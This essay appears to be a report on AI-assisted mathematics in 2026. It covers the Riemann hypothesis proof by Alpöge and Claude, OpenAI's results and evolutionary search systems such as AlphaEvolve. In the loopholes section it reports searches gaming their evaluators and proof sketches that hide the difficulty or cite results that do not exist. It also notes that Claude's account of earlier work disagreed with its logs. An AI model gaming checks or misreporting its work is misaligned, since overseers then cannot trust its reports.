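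The rumor was wrong: Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a problem close to Navier–Stokes, not a Millennium problem. But it was useful because it gave OpenAI a reason to try every Millennium problem at once and spend millions of dollars. Willison suggests that just knowing an unpublished solution exists might now be enough to set off a similar race.

By both sides' accounts, the 88 hours of work built on earlier research. Martínez-Zoroa had developed the central techniques in a doctoral dissertation in 2021, and the result with a rough force followed two years later. The remaining obstacle was making the force smooth. The agents did this for Navier–Stokes in days, which is remarkable, but they replaced the last stage of a program that had already taken people years. If the model was trained on the pair's drafts, the agents also had help with that stage. The case provides little evidence about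 whether 10,000 agents could develop the original method themselves.

### An exotic sphere

OpenAI's next famous result, dated December 4, might eventually provide a better test. An internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The four-sphere is the four-dimensional counterpart of an ordinary sphere's two-dimensional surface. The conjecture was that every smooth space with the same basic shape as the four-sphere is smoothly equivalent to it, meaning that some map between the two is smooth in both directions. The model constructed an exotic sphere, a space that matches the four-sphere continuously but not smoothly.

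To show that two spaces are smoothly different, one has to rule out every possible smooth map between them. Mathematicians usually do this by computing an invariant, a quantity or algebraic object that smoothly equivalent spaces must share, and showing that it differs. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the main paper uses an invariant derived from Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory. The Lean proof instead counts monopoles, which are solutions of certain equations from physics. *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reported that nobody had run the Lean proof, but GeekRadar describes a public build that accepted it with no unproved steps.

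The release consists of six papers totaling about 465 pages, according to a Chinese news report (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*). OpenAI calls them unpolished research material and attributes them to an unnamed model. Unlike in September, it hasn't said how many agents, hours or tokens the work took, or what it cost. The two routes to an exotic sphere could have come from groups working in parallel, from one agent that kept going after its first success, or from a later run that used an earlier result. OpenAI filed the work in the same repository as its October results, most of which came from a single prompt, but this doesn't show that it used the same procedure.

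## What did the proof of the Riemann hypothesis take?

The Riemann hypothesis was one of the five Millennium problems on which OpenAI's agents had nothing to report in September. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof with a four-page letter about how he and Claude had found it. According to the letter, they worked together, with Alpöge setting the direction for much of the way and struggling to keep up at the end. As Mowshowitz notes, the letter's rough timeline, which Claude compiled by searching back through the work, covers 41 days, from October 6 to November 16.

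| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 6 | OpenAI publishes an argument that Alpöge recognizes as a simple case of a known method |
| October 9 | A way of differentiating that gives numbers divisible by high powers of many primes |
| From October 19 | A short new proof of an easier version of the hypothesis, the "toy setting" |
| October 20 | The final choice of a sum over primes for the proof to control |
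| November 16 | The generalized Riemann hypothesis |

The proof covers both the Riemann hypothesis and the generalized hypothesis, which is the same claim about Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

The letter is so compressed that one expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the Lean proof was the only reason to take the letter seriously. Several people have since written guides to the Lean code, and these guides make the main ideas easier to follow.

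### A method for counting solutions

Alpöge calls the proof a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, which concerns a version of the Riemann hypothesis for finite fields. A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements, such as the remainders after division by a prime. The finite-field version limits how many solutions an equation like y² = f(x) can have. For example, if the field has about 10,000 elements and f is a cubic, the expected number of solutions is about 10,000, and the true number differs from this by at most about 200. André Weil proved this version for equations in two variables in the 1940s, and Pierre Deligne extended it to more variables in the 1970s.

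Stepanov's 1969 proof uses a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, so there are at most d solutions. This limit is far too weak unless the polynomial vanishes many times at each solution, as x² vanishes twice at 0. The number of times it vanishes at a solution is called its multiplicity there. If a polynomial of degree 1,020,000 vanishes 100 times at each solution, there are at most 10,200 solutions.

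Differentiation can show that a polynomial has a repeated zero. For example, x² has a repeated zero at 0, so its derivative 2x is also zero there. But a whole number has no variable to differentiate with respect to, which makes it hard to extend Stepanov's method to ordinary primes.

### What OpenAI's release contributed

OpenAI's October 6 release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Until then, mathematicians could not rule out zeros arbitrarily close to the line where the real part is 1. The new theorem limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to x to roughly x^(7/8), ignoring logarithms. For x = 10^24, this limit is about 10^21, compared with about 10^12 under the Riemann hypothesis.

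This result was the exception to OpenAI's single-prompt procedure, but it is unclear how much people contributed. When Quanta Magazine asked why one of the company's papers, apparently this one, named no authors, a spokesperson said the paper was "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI".

Alpöge singles out a less prominent part, which he calls the Siegel argument. OpenAI could have omitted it without losing a theorem, because another trick already gave a stronger result, and Alpöge praises the company's taste for including it. He immediately recognized it as Stepanov's method without multiplicity, meaning that the function it constructs vanishes only once at each point. This step appears in the timeline as the "Stepanov determinant". A determinant is a number calculated from a square table. It is zero whenever two rows are equal, which makes it convenient for building a function that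 vanishes at chosen points.

This argument would add nothing to a count of theorems, but it was useful because Alpöge knew a similar proof from 1969, which suggested raising the multiplicity next.

### The toy setting

The toy setting is the finite-field version of the hypothesis, where the answer was already known. Alpöge sketches a new proof in a footnote. For each of the q remainders x, let t(x) be 1 if f(x) is a nonzero square, −1 if it isn't a square, and 0 if f(x) is zero. The equation y² = f(x) has 1 + t(x) solutions for each x. If M is the sum of all the t(x), there are q + M solutions in total, and the task is to show that M is no larger than about √q.

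The argument links k copies of the variable in a chain, x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + xₖ₋₁xₖ. Let N be the sum of the products t(x₁)t(x₂)…t(xₖ) over all choices for which q divides this expression. A standard calculation with waves (Fourier analysis) gives

qN = Mᵏ + R,

where R is everything left over. Geometry shows that the main contributions to qN and Mᵏ have opposite signs. When both are on the same side of the equation, they therefore reinforce each other instead of canceling, so Mᵏ can't be larger than R. And R is easy to estimate: it is at most q^((k+3)/2). Taking the k-th root, M is at most about q^(1/2 + 3/(2k)).

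A chain of 30 variables gives an exponent of 0.55, and a chain of 300 gives 0.505. Lengthening the chain brings the bound as close to √q as anyone wants. The idea makes a famously difficult theorem look almost easy, and Alpöge calls it "new and shocking". He says he had been trying to combine it with a quite different idea, presumably Stepanov's, and that he knew the Riemann hypothesis would be proved, given enough all-nighters, only once he had this proof.

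### From finite fields to primes

The toy proof doesn't apply to the zeta function, so somebody had to find a setting where similar steps would work. Alpöge says he guided the pair to it. The setting involves elliptic curves with complex multiplication, which have an unusually large number of symmetries, and theta functions, which are highly symmetric infinite sums.

The October 9 step provides a substitute for differentiating whole numbers. For about half of all primes p, the a-th derivative of a certain theta function at one point is, after rescaling, divisible by p raised to roughly the power a/p. For a = 700 and p = 7, that is about 7^100. A nonzero whole number divisible by 7^100 must be at least that large. Showing by other means that the derivative is not too big therefore gives an upper limit on a sum over primes, but not a lower limit.

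By October 20, Alpöge had settled on the sum of Λ(n)(X/n − 1) over all n up to X, where Λ(n) is ln p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise. For X = 1,000,000, its expected value is about 12.2 million, and the error is less than 50 if the Riemann hypothesis is true. A zero with real part 0.6 would make the error repeatedly reach a size of order X^0.6 in both the positive and negative directions, so showing that the error never gets that high is enough to rule out such a zero, however low the error goes.

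The same sum is at the center of the finished proof, according to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean code. The proof combines several sums of this kind and shows that the combined error stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε), for any small ε, throughout long ranges such as a million to a billion. Standard analysis then excludes every zero to the right of the critical line, and the symmetry of the zeros excludes those to the left. According to the guide, all the difficulty lies in proving the bound on the error.

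### About √X theta lifts

To prove that limit, Alpöge and Claude needed more multiplicity. They first found a version with multiplicity two, using automorphic forms, which generalize the modular forms in Wiles's proof. They could then gain more through theta lifts, which turn an automorphic form with one group of symmetries into one with a different group. Each further lift imitates one more unit of multiplicity. Alpöge writes that by this point he could see they would succeed, but he had little mastery of the automorphic forms involved.

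Claude suggested making the chain of lifts about √X long for a sum of length X. That means about 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million, and about a million lifts for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expected this detail to astonish fellow mathematicians, though he adds that he can't see what else the length could have been. The multiplicity in Stepanov's proof is also of the order of √q.

This idea was the most important step in the proof, and accounts differ slightly in how much of it they credit to Claude. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity by a chain of theta lifts. But in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge writes that the toy setting "led us to examine chaining theta lifts", and he attributes only the length to Claude.

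### How large is the result?

*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Claude also drafted a written version with Alpöge. It passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it.

These numbers are a poor measure of how much work the theorem needs. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that on November 25, five days after the original came out, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a rewritten proof of the same statements. It has about 76,000 lines, almost 230 times fewer than the original. Alpöge had expected something like this and warned that he might have built "lots of strange suboptimal choices" into the argument. If he did, some of the original's length is due to human guidance.

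The original proof is also much wider than it is deep. A Lean file can import results from other files, and the longest chain of imports is 203 files long. In principle, thousands of agents could have written most of the code in parallel once someone had laid out the plan. The mathematical plan is harder to divide, because the chain of lifts generalizes the multiplicity-two version, which improves on the multiplicity-one argument. Alpöge and Claude might have found these steps in another order, but the letter suggests that each prompted the next.

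The proof draws on a great deal of existing theory. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that it uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, sorted the Lean files of five proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, more than any other, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Zador, who is not a mathematician, warns that software did the sorting.

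Zador also reports that, as far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The breadth of the proof fits this comparison, but Alpöge's account doesn't, because a brute-force search wouldn't need a toy setting or a half-remembered proof from 1969. The expectation that a proof would require years of theory-building was partly right, but people had already built most of the theory for other purposes.

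### The dispute over the human share

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, argued in November that AI could not have produced the proof alone. Quanta Magazine wrote more cautiously that the proof, unlike other recent results obtained with AI, "seems to have required" the expertise of the person guiding the AI. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, attributes the proof to "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model.

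The letter supports the claim that Claude did not prove the Riemann hypothesis alone. Alpöge recognized the Siegel argument, had the toy setting and chose the setting that replaced it. His statements about his own contribution are fairly believable, because he would have more to gain from crediting Claude. He works for Anthropic, which went public the day before the announcement.

Alpöge's account gives some support to the view that Claude could have done it alone. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he has yet to master large parts of the argument. The guides to the proof also leave its hardest part unproved. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) is a short paper that derives the hypothesis but omits the proof of the key arithmetic bound. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide reduces the corresponding inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves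 none of them outright. People have been able to rewrite the easier analysis quickly, but the hard part depends on automorphic forms, which Alpöge says he doesn't know well.

Mowshowitz puts more weight on Claude's contribution, having concluded in August that the barrier is often asking the right question. The Riemann hypothesis tests this view better than most problems, because nobody can suspect the developers of picking an obscure problem that happened to suit AI. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had for decades named this problem as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. But questions differ in how much help they give. Anyone can ask for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, while asking for an automorphic version of a particular finite-field argument takes a great deal of expertise, and choosing that request may have been most of the discovery.

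In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), calls Alpöge perhaps the person most adept at getting new theorems out of AI. He doesn't know how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more compute, but suspects some of both. His post at first compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing the proof on a library shelf. After a reader objected, Calegari agreed that the comparison unintentionally suggested a lack of agency and added that he doesn't know how to judge the achievement.

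Bylines don't show how much humans helped either, because similar amounts of help could be credited differently under different policies. Anthropic named Claude as the author of the two-thirds result, OpenAI has signed its recent papers only with the company's name, and Alpöge announced this proof under his own name.

### Other attempts on the same problem

Nobody ran a controlled comparison, but AI companies had tried the Riemann hypothesis in other ways during the preceding months.

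| Attempt | Who chose the direction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two Claude sessions, ending in August | Mostly Claude, with encouragement from a non-mathematician | 67.2% of zeros on the line |
| OpenAI's agents, September | OpenAI's researchers and the agents | None reported |
| OpenAI, by October 6 | Unknown | No zeros with real part above 7/8 |
| Alpöge and Claude, to November 16 | Alpöge at first, Claude increasingly | Full proof |

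The only attempt known to have had a number theorist in charge was also the only one that succeeded, which is some evidence that expertise mattered. But this attempt came last, so it probably had the strongest model, and it could use an argument that OpenAI had published only on October 6. OpenAI had cut its own September attempt short. Any of these differences could explain the outcome.

### What the logs would decide

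Claude was able to search the work for its timeline, so detailed records must exist. They would be worth having, because Claude's account of the two-thirds result disagreed with its logs more than once. Alpöge similarly warns that in the parts of his letter where Claude is the expert, he is partly paraphrasing a summary he can't vouch for.

Logs of the conversations would show who first suggested chaining theta lifts, how often Alpöge rejected a direction that Claude proposed, and whether he was right to. The rejections matter because a finished proof doesn't record them. An expert who kept Claude away from many dead ends could have been essential even if he contributed no step to the Lean code. If the logs show that, after the toy setting, Alpöge mostly approved whatever Claude proposed, then his share was large but came early.

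Even with complete logs, we could not tell what would have happened without the expert. To find out, Anthropic would have to rerun the same model from several points in the timeline, with a generic prompt and no internet access. One run could start with the literature as it stood on October 6, another with the notes from October 20, and a third with the version that reached multiplicity two. If the model finished the proof only from the third point, his guidance up to that point would look necessary for a model of that ability. If it also finished from October 6, his guidance would have saved time at most. The test would be valid only if the model's training ended before the proof came out.

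### Where the persistence came from

This was a research program, and Alpöge supplied at least part of its continuity. He writes that as a student he secretly planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis decades later, and tried to become familiar with every tool that might be relevant. This preparation is probably why he recognized Stepanov's method in an argument with a modest result. The 41 days don't include it, just as the years Wiles spent on Fermat's last theorem don't include his earlier training.

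Part of the continuity came from outside Anthropic. OpenAI's models and researchers produced the October argument, and Alpöge developed it further without any agreement between the companies. In his letter, he also thanks 17 people by name, including Jarred Sumner, who had prompted Claude in August, and Ralph Furman, who had studied the two-thirds result. He doesn't say there what each of them contributed.

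Claude's part in keeping the work going is the hardest to assess. Tao says only that Alpöge used an internal AI model, and Anthropic has not reported the number of sessions, agents or tokens. Claude might have answered one request at a time or run for days between messages, as it did for Sumner.

### A manuscript written without AI

Persistence alone doesn't guarantee a proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo proposing a different proof of the generalized hypothesis. Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, described it as "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, also at Stanford, had spent months reading it and giving Masullo extensive comments. The plan had been for Masullo to spend a year at Stanford polishing the draft before it was announced. Masullo says the work took 12 years, according to EconoTimes'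 *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026).

*The Music of the Primes* (Masullo, 2026) builds toward a trace formula, an equation that computes one quantity in two ways, here from the zeros and from the primes. The chapter that is supposed to locate the zeros takes up only two pages in the table of contents. Perhaps the last step is short once the formula is in place, or perhaps Masullo had not finished writing the chapter when the draft had to come out.

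About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in it, found with the help of AI models. Calegari doubts that the proof will work, but he doesn't take such reports at face value, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. By November 25, according to Mowshowitz, Masullo was saying that the manuscript was far from ready and had a number of problems. The manuscript is not yet a proof, but if Masullo can repair it, it will show that one person could have reached the goal by sustained work without AI, though over a much longer time.

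### Could one agent have supplied it?

Running for 41 days would not have been the main obstacle. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would write about 350 million tokens in that time, less than 0.3% of what OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes. At the price Willison applied to OpenAI's tokens, the run would cost less than $20,000.

An agent could have read all of OpenAI's October papers within days, and Stepanov's method is famous enough that it might have noticed the resemblance. But it would also have had to decide to spend weeks working on that idea. In August, Claude left the obstacle that led to its best result unused for half a day, until Sumner asked for new ideas. Alpöge seems not to have needed prompting, since he had already wanted to solve this problem for most of his life.

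Claude's unaided refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is evidence on the other side. Claude found the core of the refutation on October 16, while Alpöge was still looking for the right setting. Anthropic has not said whether it also had the same model work on the Riemann hypothesis unaided.

An agent that started before October 6 would have had to find the Siegel argument itself or wait for OpenAI to publish it. Waiting takes no intelligence, since a program could check for new papers each day, give them to a fresh copy of the model with the notes so far, and ask whether anything had changed. Work toward the goal could continue this way for years, even if no copy of the model ran for longer than an afternoon.

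## Can an evolutionary search program supply the persistence instead of the AI?

Programs that call a language model repeatedly are older than the results of 2026. Google DeepMind published FunSearch in December 2023 and its successor, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. Both are evolutionary search programs, which keep a collection of candidate solutions, score each one, and prompt a language model for variations on the best. Ordinary code stores the goal and controls whether the search continues, so the model doesn't have to do either.

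### The loop

A person first writes the evaluator and supplies a simple candidate to start from. A candidate is usually a short computer program that produces a mathematical object, such as a set of points. The search then repeats the same steps:

1. The search program picks a few candidates from its database as parents, favoring those with high scores.
2. It puts the parents into a prompt and asks the language model for a better version.
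3. The evaluator runs the new candidate and scores the result.
4. If the candidate is valid, the search program adds it to the database with its score.

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used FunSearch to look for cap sets. These are sets of points with no three on a line, in a grid that has three positions in each direction and wraps around at the edges. In eight dimensions, where the grid has 3^8 = 6,561 points, the largest known cap set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. People had written a skeleton that adds points one at a time, so the model only had to write the function that determines which point to try next.

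Each prompt contained two earlier versions of this function and the first line of a third, which the model completed. FunSearch used about a million such completions. The model did not change during the search, so the two functions in each prompt were its only record of earlier attempts. To avoid getting stuck on one idea, the search program divided its database into "islands". Periodically, it emptied the worst half of them and restarted each with a copy of a good program from a surviving island.

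### One round with numbers

One of the problems that AlphaEvolve later improved is small enough to try by hand. Take a set of whole numbers that includes 0. List all the different sums of two members, counting a member plus itself, and all the different results of subtracting one member from another. Differences tend to outnumber sums, because 1 + 4 equals 4 + 1 but 1 − 4 does not equal 4 − 1. If a set has S sums, D differences and largest member m, its score is

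1 + ln(D/S) / ln(2m + 1).

Mathematicians want to know the value of a constant that measures how far differences can outnumber sums. The score of any set is a proven lower bound on this constant, so a higher score means a stronger theorem.

Suppose the database contains three sets. The search program picks the best two, {0, 1, 3} and {0, 1, 2, 5}, as parents, and the model proposes three new sets.

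| Set | Origin | Differences | Sums | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1, 2, 3} | Database | 7 | 7 | 1.000 |
| {0, 1, 3} | Database, parent | 7 | 6 | 1.079 |
| {0, 1, 2, 5} | Database, parent | 11 | 9 | 1.084 |
| {0, 1, 3, 4} | New | 9 | 9 | 1.000 |
| {0, 1, 3, 7} | New | 13 | 10 | 1.097 |
| {0, 1, 4, 6} | New | 13 | 10 | 1.102 |

The first proposal lowers the score. The other two have the same number of sums as each other and the same number of differences, but {0, 1, 4, 6} scores higher because its largest member is smaller. It becomes the most likely parent for the next round, which might produce {0, 1, 4, 9, 11}, with a score of 1.107. In the real search, the candidates were programs and the sets were far larger. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system raised the record from 1.1446 to 1.1584.

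The search works because the evaluator ranks 1.102 above 1.084 even when both are well short of the record. The model can propose a slight improvement without a plan for reaching the record, and the database keeps it.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of model calls. AlphaEvolve can edit whole files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of calls. It also benefits from stronger models, whereas FunSearch did not.

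For most mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve's candidates are search methods. Each method gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the model can therefore start a fast computation that goes through millions of objects. Methods that make large improvements tend to do well early in a run, and fine-tuning methods replace them later.

The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers, which needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. According to Novikov and colleagues, the search method that found it came from 15 successive changes to the starting code. Later changes built on earlier ones, but no single call to the model had to plan all 15.

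Google now offers AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, they must supply working code and the measures for scoring it. Others have built open-source versions. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used one, OpenEvolve, to find tables of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible but no forbidden pattern.

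Of the four scales from the opening section, AlphaEvolve can rank high on duration, since a run can last as long as its operator likes. It ranks low on autonomy, because the rule for choosing parents is fixed and the model only suggests changes to the code in its prompt. It also ranks low on control over resources, because the operator sets the number of calls and the time for each evaluation. Its goal persistence is high, but only for the system as a whole, because the evaluator and the database outlast every call while the model retains nothing between calls. Soares's critics described something similar when they argued that a whole can pursue a goal that its parts don't share.

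### Sixty-seven problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to Quanta Magazine, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Some of the matched results were probably already the best possible. The paper covers every problem the group tried, including those it tried only briefly, so readers can examine the failures as well as the successes.

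Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, and the group went through a new one every day or two. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the right field might have obtained any one result in a few months. So on these problems, the loop replaced months of a person's persistence. But Georgiev and colleagues say AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that are already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had found because the right combination of standard ideas takes so long to find. They doubt it is the right tool for problems that need deep new insights.

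Besides an evaluator, the preparation included writing a prompt, and AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the subject wrote it. One experiment looked for the smallest possible Nikodym sets in a plane of q × q points. A set is Nikodym if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q · ln q points. The group then told it that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, but not how to build one, and it eventually found several. For q = 10,201, these quantities are about 94,000 and 1.03 million. Alpöge had a similar advantage in August, when he ran Claude on problems that OpenAI had just shown to be solvable.

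The prompts also included encouragement such as "You can do this", which Gómez-Serrano said seemed to help, though nobody in the group knew why. A program inserted these messages, whereas Jarred Sumner had typed similar ones to Claude by hand.

Extra calls made up for a weaker model only on easy problems. On a problem about how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but it beat the published bound for a few dollars. On Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

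An evaluator's score can also leave out the most interesting part of a result. In October 2025 five mathematicians had AlphaEvolve look for large values of the d-invariant, a measure of complexity that arises in the study of permutations. They ran it overnight and got about 50 lines of code. When the number of shuffled items was a power of two, the code shrank to about five lines, and the mathematicians realized it described enormous hypercubes, a structure no one had noticed in 50 years. The score didn't measure hypercubes, so people had to read the program to discover them.

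The effect of such systems on the overall pace of discovery is hard to see. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a review of public data from August, concluded that mathematical results were appearing somewhat faster, but found no dramatic acceleration in optimization, the kind of work AlphaEvolve was built for. Companies may have made discoveries they haven't published.

### Loopholes in the score

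AlphaEvolve often found ways to score well without solving the problem, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". For example, an evaluator might check only certain points to confirm that a function is positive, and the search would find a function that was negative between them. In *math discovery at scale*, Tao describes a search for polygons in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first evaluator accepted distances that were almost equal, so the search could pass by placing points practically on top of one another.

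An evolutionary search can exploit loopholes in its evaluator without any part of the system intending to. Selection keeps whatever scores well, and a loophole is often easier to find than a good construction. Like a chess program, the search gets around obstacles only within what its evaluator measures, but it treats a weakness in the evaluator like any other route to a higher score. People therefore have to watch the results and repair the evaluator, and a count of model calls leaves out this contribution too.

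Lean closes most of these loopholes for proofs because it rejects proofs with gaps, but the statement being proved can still be wrong. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) ran an AI prover on conjectures that other people had translated into Lean. The prover "disproved" the Poincaré conjecture because the Lean version was missing a hypothesis.

### No slope toward a proof

A good score has to distinguish between failed attempts. Georgiev and colleagues searched for an arrangement of cylinders in which every cylinder touches every other. The search was faster and more successful with a score based on the distances between cylinders than with the more obvious score, the number of cylinders that touch. The distance-based score rises as two cylinders move closer together, while the number that touch stays the same until they meet.

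Proofs are like the first version of the cylinder problem. Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so Wiles's 1993 proof, which had one gap, would have received the same score as a blank page. A model can use Lean's error messages to find where a proof fails, and often to fix a wrong step, but not to judge whether the overall plan is any good.

For the same reason, AlphaEvolve usually helps with only one side of a question. A set with a score of 1.1584 proves that the constant is at least that large. Proving that the constant is at most some other number requires ruling out every possible set, and there is no single object to improve. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim of this second kind, about infinitely many zeros. A search could have looked for a counterexample, but every known zero was exactly on the line, so no candidate would have scored better than another. Claude's agent E2 had the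 same problem in August.

Some proofs reduce to finding one good object. In *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025), AlphaEvolve found finite structures that strengthen theorems about how hard it is to solve certain optimization problems even approximately. Mathematicians already knew how to turn such a structure into a theorem. Someone has to prove a connection like this between object and theorem before the search can start, and for a famous open problem that may be the hardest part.

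### Rating unfinished proofs

Google DeepMind tried to give evolutionary search a way to rank unfinished proofs in AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for Lean proofs. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing argument and still checks the rest, so an unfinished proof can be a precise sketch with marked gaps. The evolutionary version of the system keeps a database of these sketches. Proof checking is "inherently binary" (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*), so the system uses a cheaper language model to compare sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty. These comparisons produce Elo ratings, like those of chess players, which the search uses to choose parents.

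The full system combined these ratings with AlphaProof, an earlier program trained to prove Lean statements. It solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, two of which had been open for 56 years, at a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about whole-number sequences. On one Erdős problem, AlphaProof filled all but one gap in a sketch. The language model then split that gap into smaller lemmas, and AlphaProof proved them all. The number of gaps filled was a useful sign of progress on that problem.

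In the top-rated sketches for problems the system failed to solve, the model had often put the whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma that restated the original problem in slightly different words. A sketch with nine proved lemmas and one of these looks 90% complete but is no closer to a proof. Telling the model not to do this didn't prevent it. Other sketches relied on "known" results that didn't exist. Like the crowded polygon points, these sketches scored well without solving the problem. Undeserved high scores are easier to get from another language model's rating than from a measurement.

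Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested whether the ratings were necessary by running a basic version, without ratings, a shared database or AlphaProof, on the nine solved problems. It made 100 independent attempts at each problem and solved all nine. The full system was two to five times cheaper on two of the problems but about twice as expensive on the others. The comparison favored the full system because it included only problems that system had already solved. When the group used smaller models, the basic version solved none of the nine, so the loop could not make up for a model that was too weak.

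### A plain loop

Even the basic version has a program that keeps the model working. Moalla and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built an efficient loop like this called h1. The model edits a Lean file, receives the errors and submits a proof. If Lean rejects the proof, another model call summarizes what worked and what failed, and discourages giving up. The next round starts from the current file and the summary. The loop runs until Lean accepts a proof or the cost reaches a cap.

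On five Erdős problems, h1 achieved better results for less money than the full AlphaProof Nexus with the same language model. With a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it also settled 8 of 236 conjectures listed as open. Successful attempts took up to 95 hours of active work, and one went through 1,123 summaries. Extending one attempt was sometimes cheaper than starting several new ones, which suggests that the notes from earlier failures were worth keeping.

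Each attempt is a bounded run, but within it the model may fail, take notes and start again more than a thousand times. A short script supplies the persistence, much like the "keep going" messages in August, and the model chooses the approach. h1 produced new theorems this way, but the problems it solved were far less deep than the Riemann hypothesis, so its success doesn't show whether the arrangement would work on problems that deep.

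### Counting lemmas and lowering bounds

Counting proved lemmas is a good way to score progress once someone has a complete plan for the proof. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that translated two research papers on Erdős problems into Lean and proved 258 lemmas and theorems, including all seven main results. Each finished lemma was progress because the papers had already established that the lemmas together were enough. An open problem has no list of lemmas known to be enough for a proof. In August, Claude's coordinator listed six subgoals for the Riemann hypothesis, but the last was the hypothesis itself.

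Numerical bounds look more promising. When Claude raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line, the last part of the improvement came from choosing a better matrix, which an evaluator could probably score. But even a share of 100% would allow exceptions, so a search that maximized this share would not prove the Riemann hypothesis.

A search program could instead try to lower b, the smallest value for which mathematicians can prove that no zero has a real part above b. Lowering b to 1/2 proves the Riemann hypothesis, so this score does measure progress toward the goal. But until October 2026 nobody had proved any value below 1, so every attempt since 1859 would have received the same score. OpenAI then reached 7/8, and Alpöge and Claude reached 1/2 the next month. Because b fell in only two large steps, a search program would have had almost no small improvements to guide it.

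The Siegel argument, the starting point of Alpöge's proof, would also have scored badly, so a search that kept only the best bound would have discarded it. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve keep some weaker candidates for variety, so it might have survived in their databases. But Alpöge chose it because he recognized the method, and a program that scored arguments only by their bounds could not have selected it on that basis.

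Some of AlphaEvolve's successors let the model make this choice. *AgentDiscover* (2026) criticizes earlier systems for only letting the model propose candidates inside a loop that people designed. In its system, an agent runs the search, deciding what to build on and what to try next, while a verifier scores the results. An ordinary program still clears the agent's working memory periodically, which saves money and helps the agent find new ideas. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) similarly uses persistent agents within an evolutionary search and has them design and run their own experiments.

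## Does a proof that nobody can read resolve the problem?

Nobody has read the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On the day of its release, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine wrote that mathematicians would probably accept it before anyone understood it, as Torres reports. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later. Whether this certification resolves the hypothesis depends on what their checks can establish, and on whether mathematicians wanted the answer or the theory they expected to come with it.

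### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained how much the phrase "checked in Lean" should mean to people. On his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he gave four questions to ask, especially when an AI system wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
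3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

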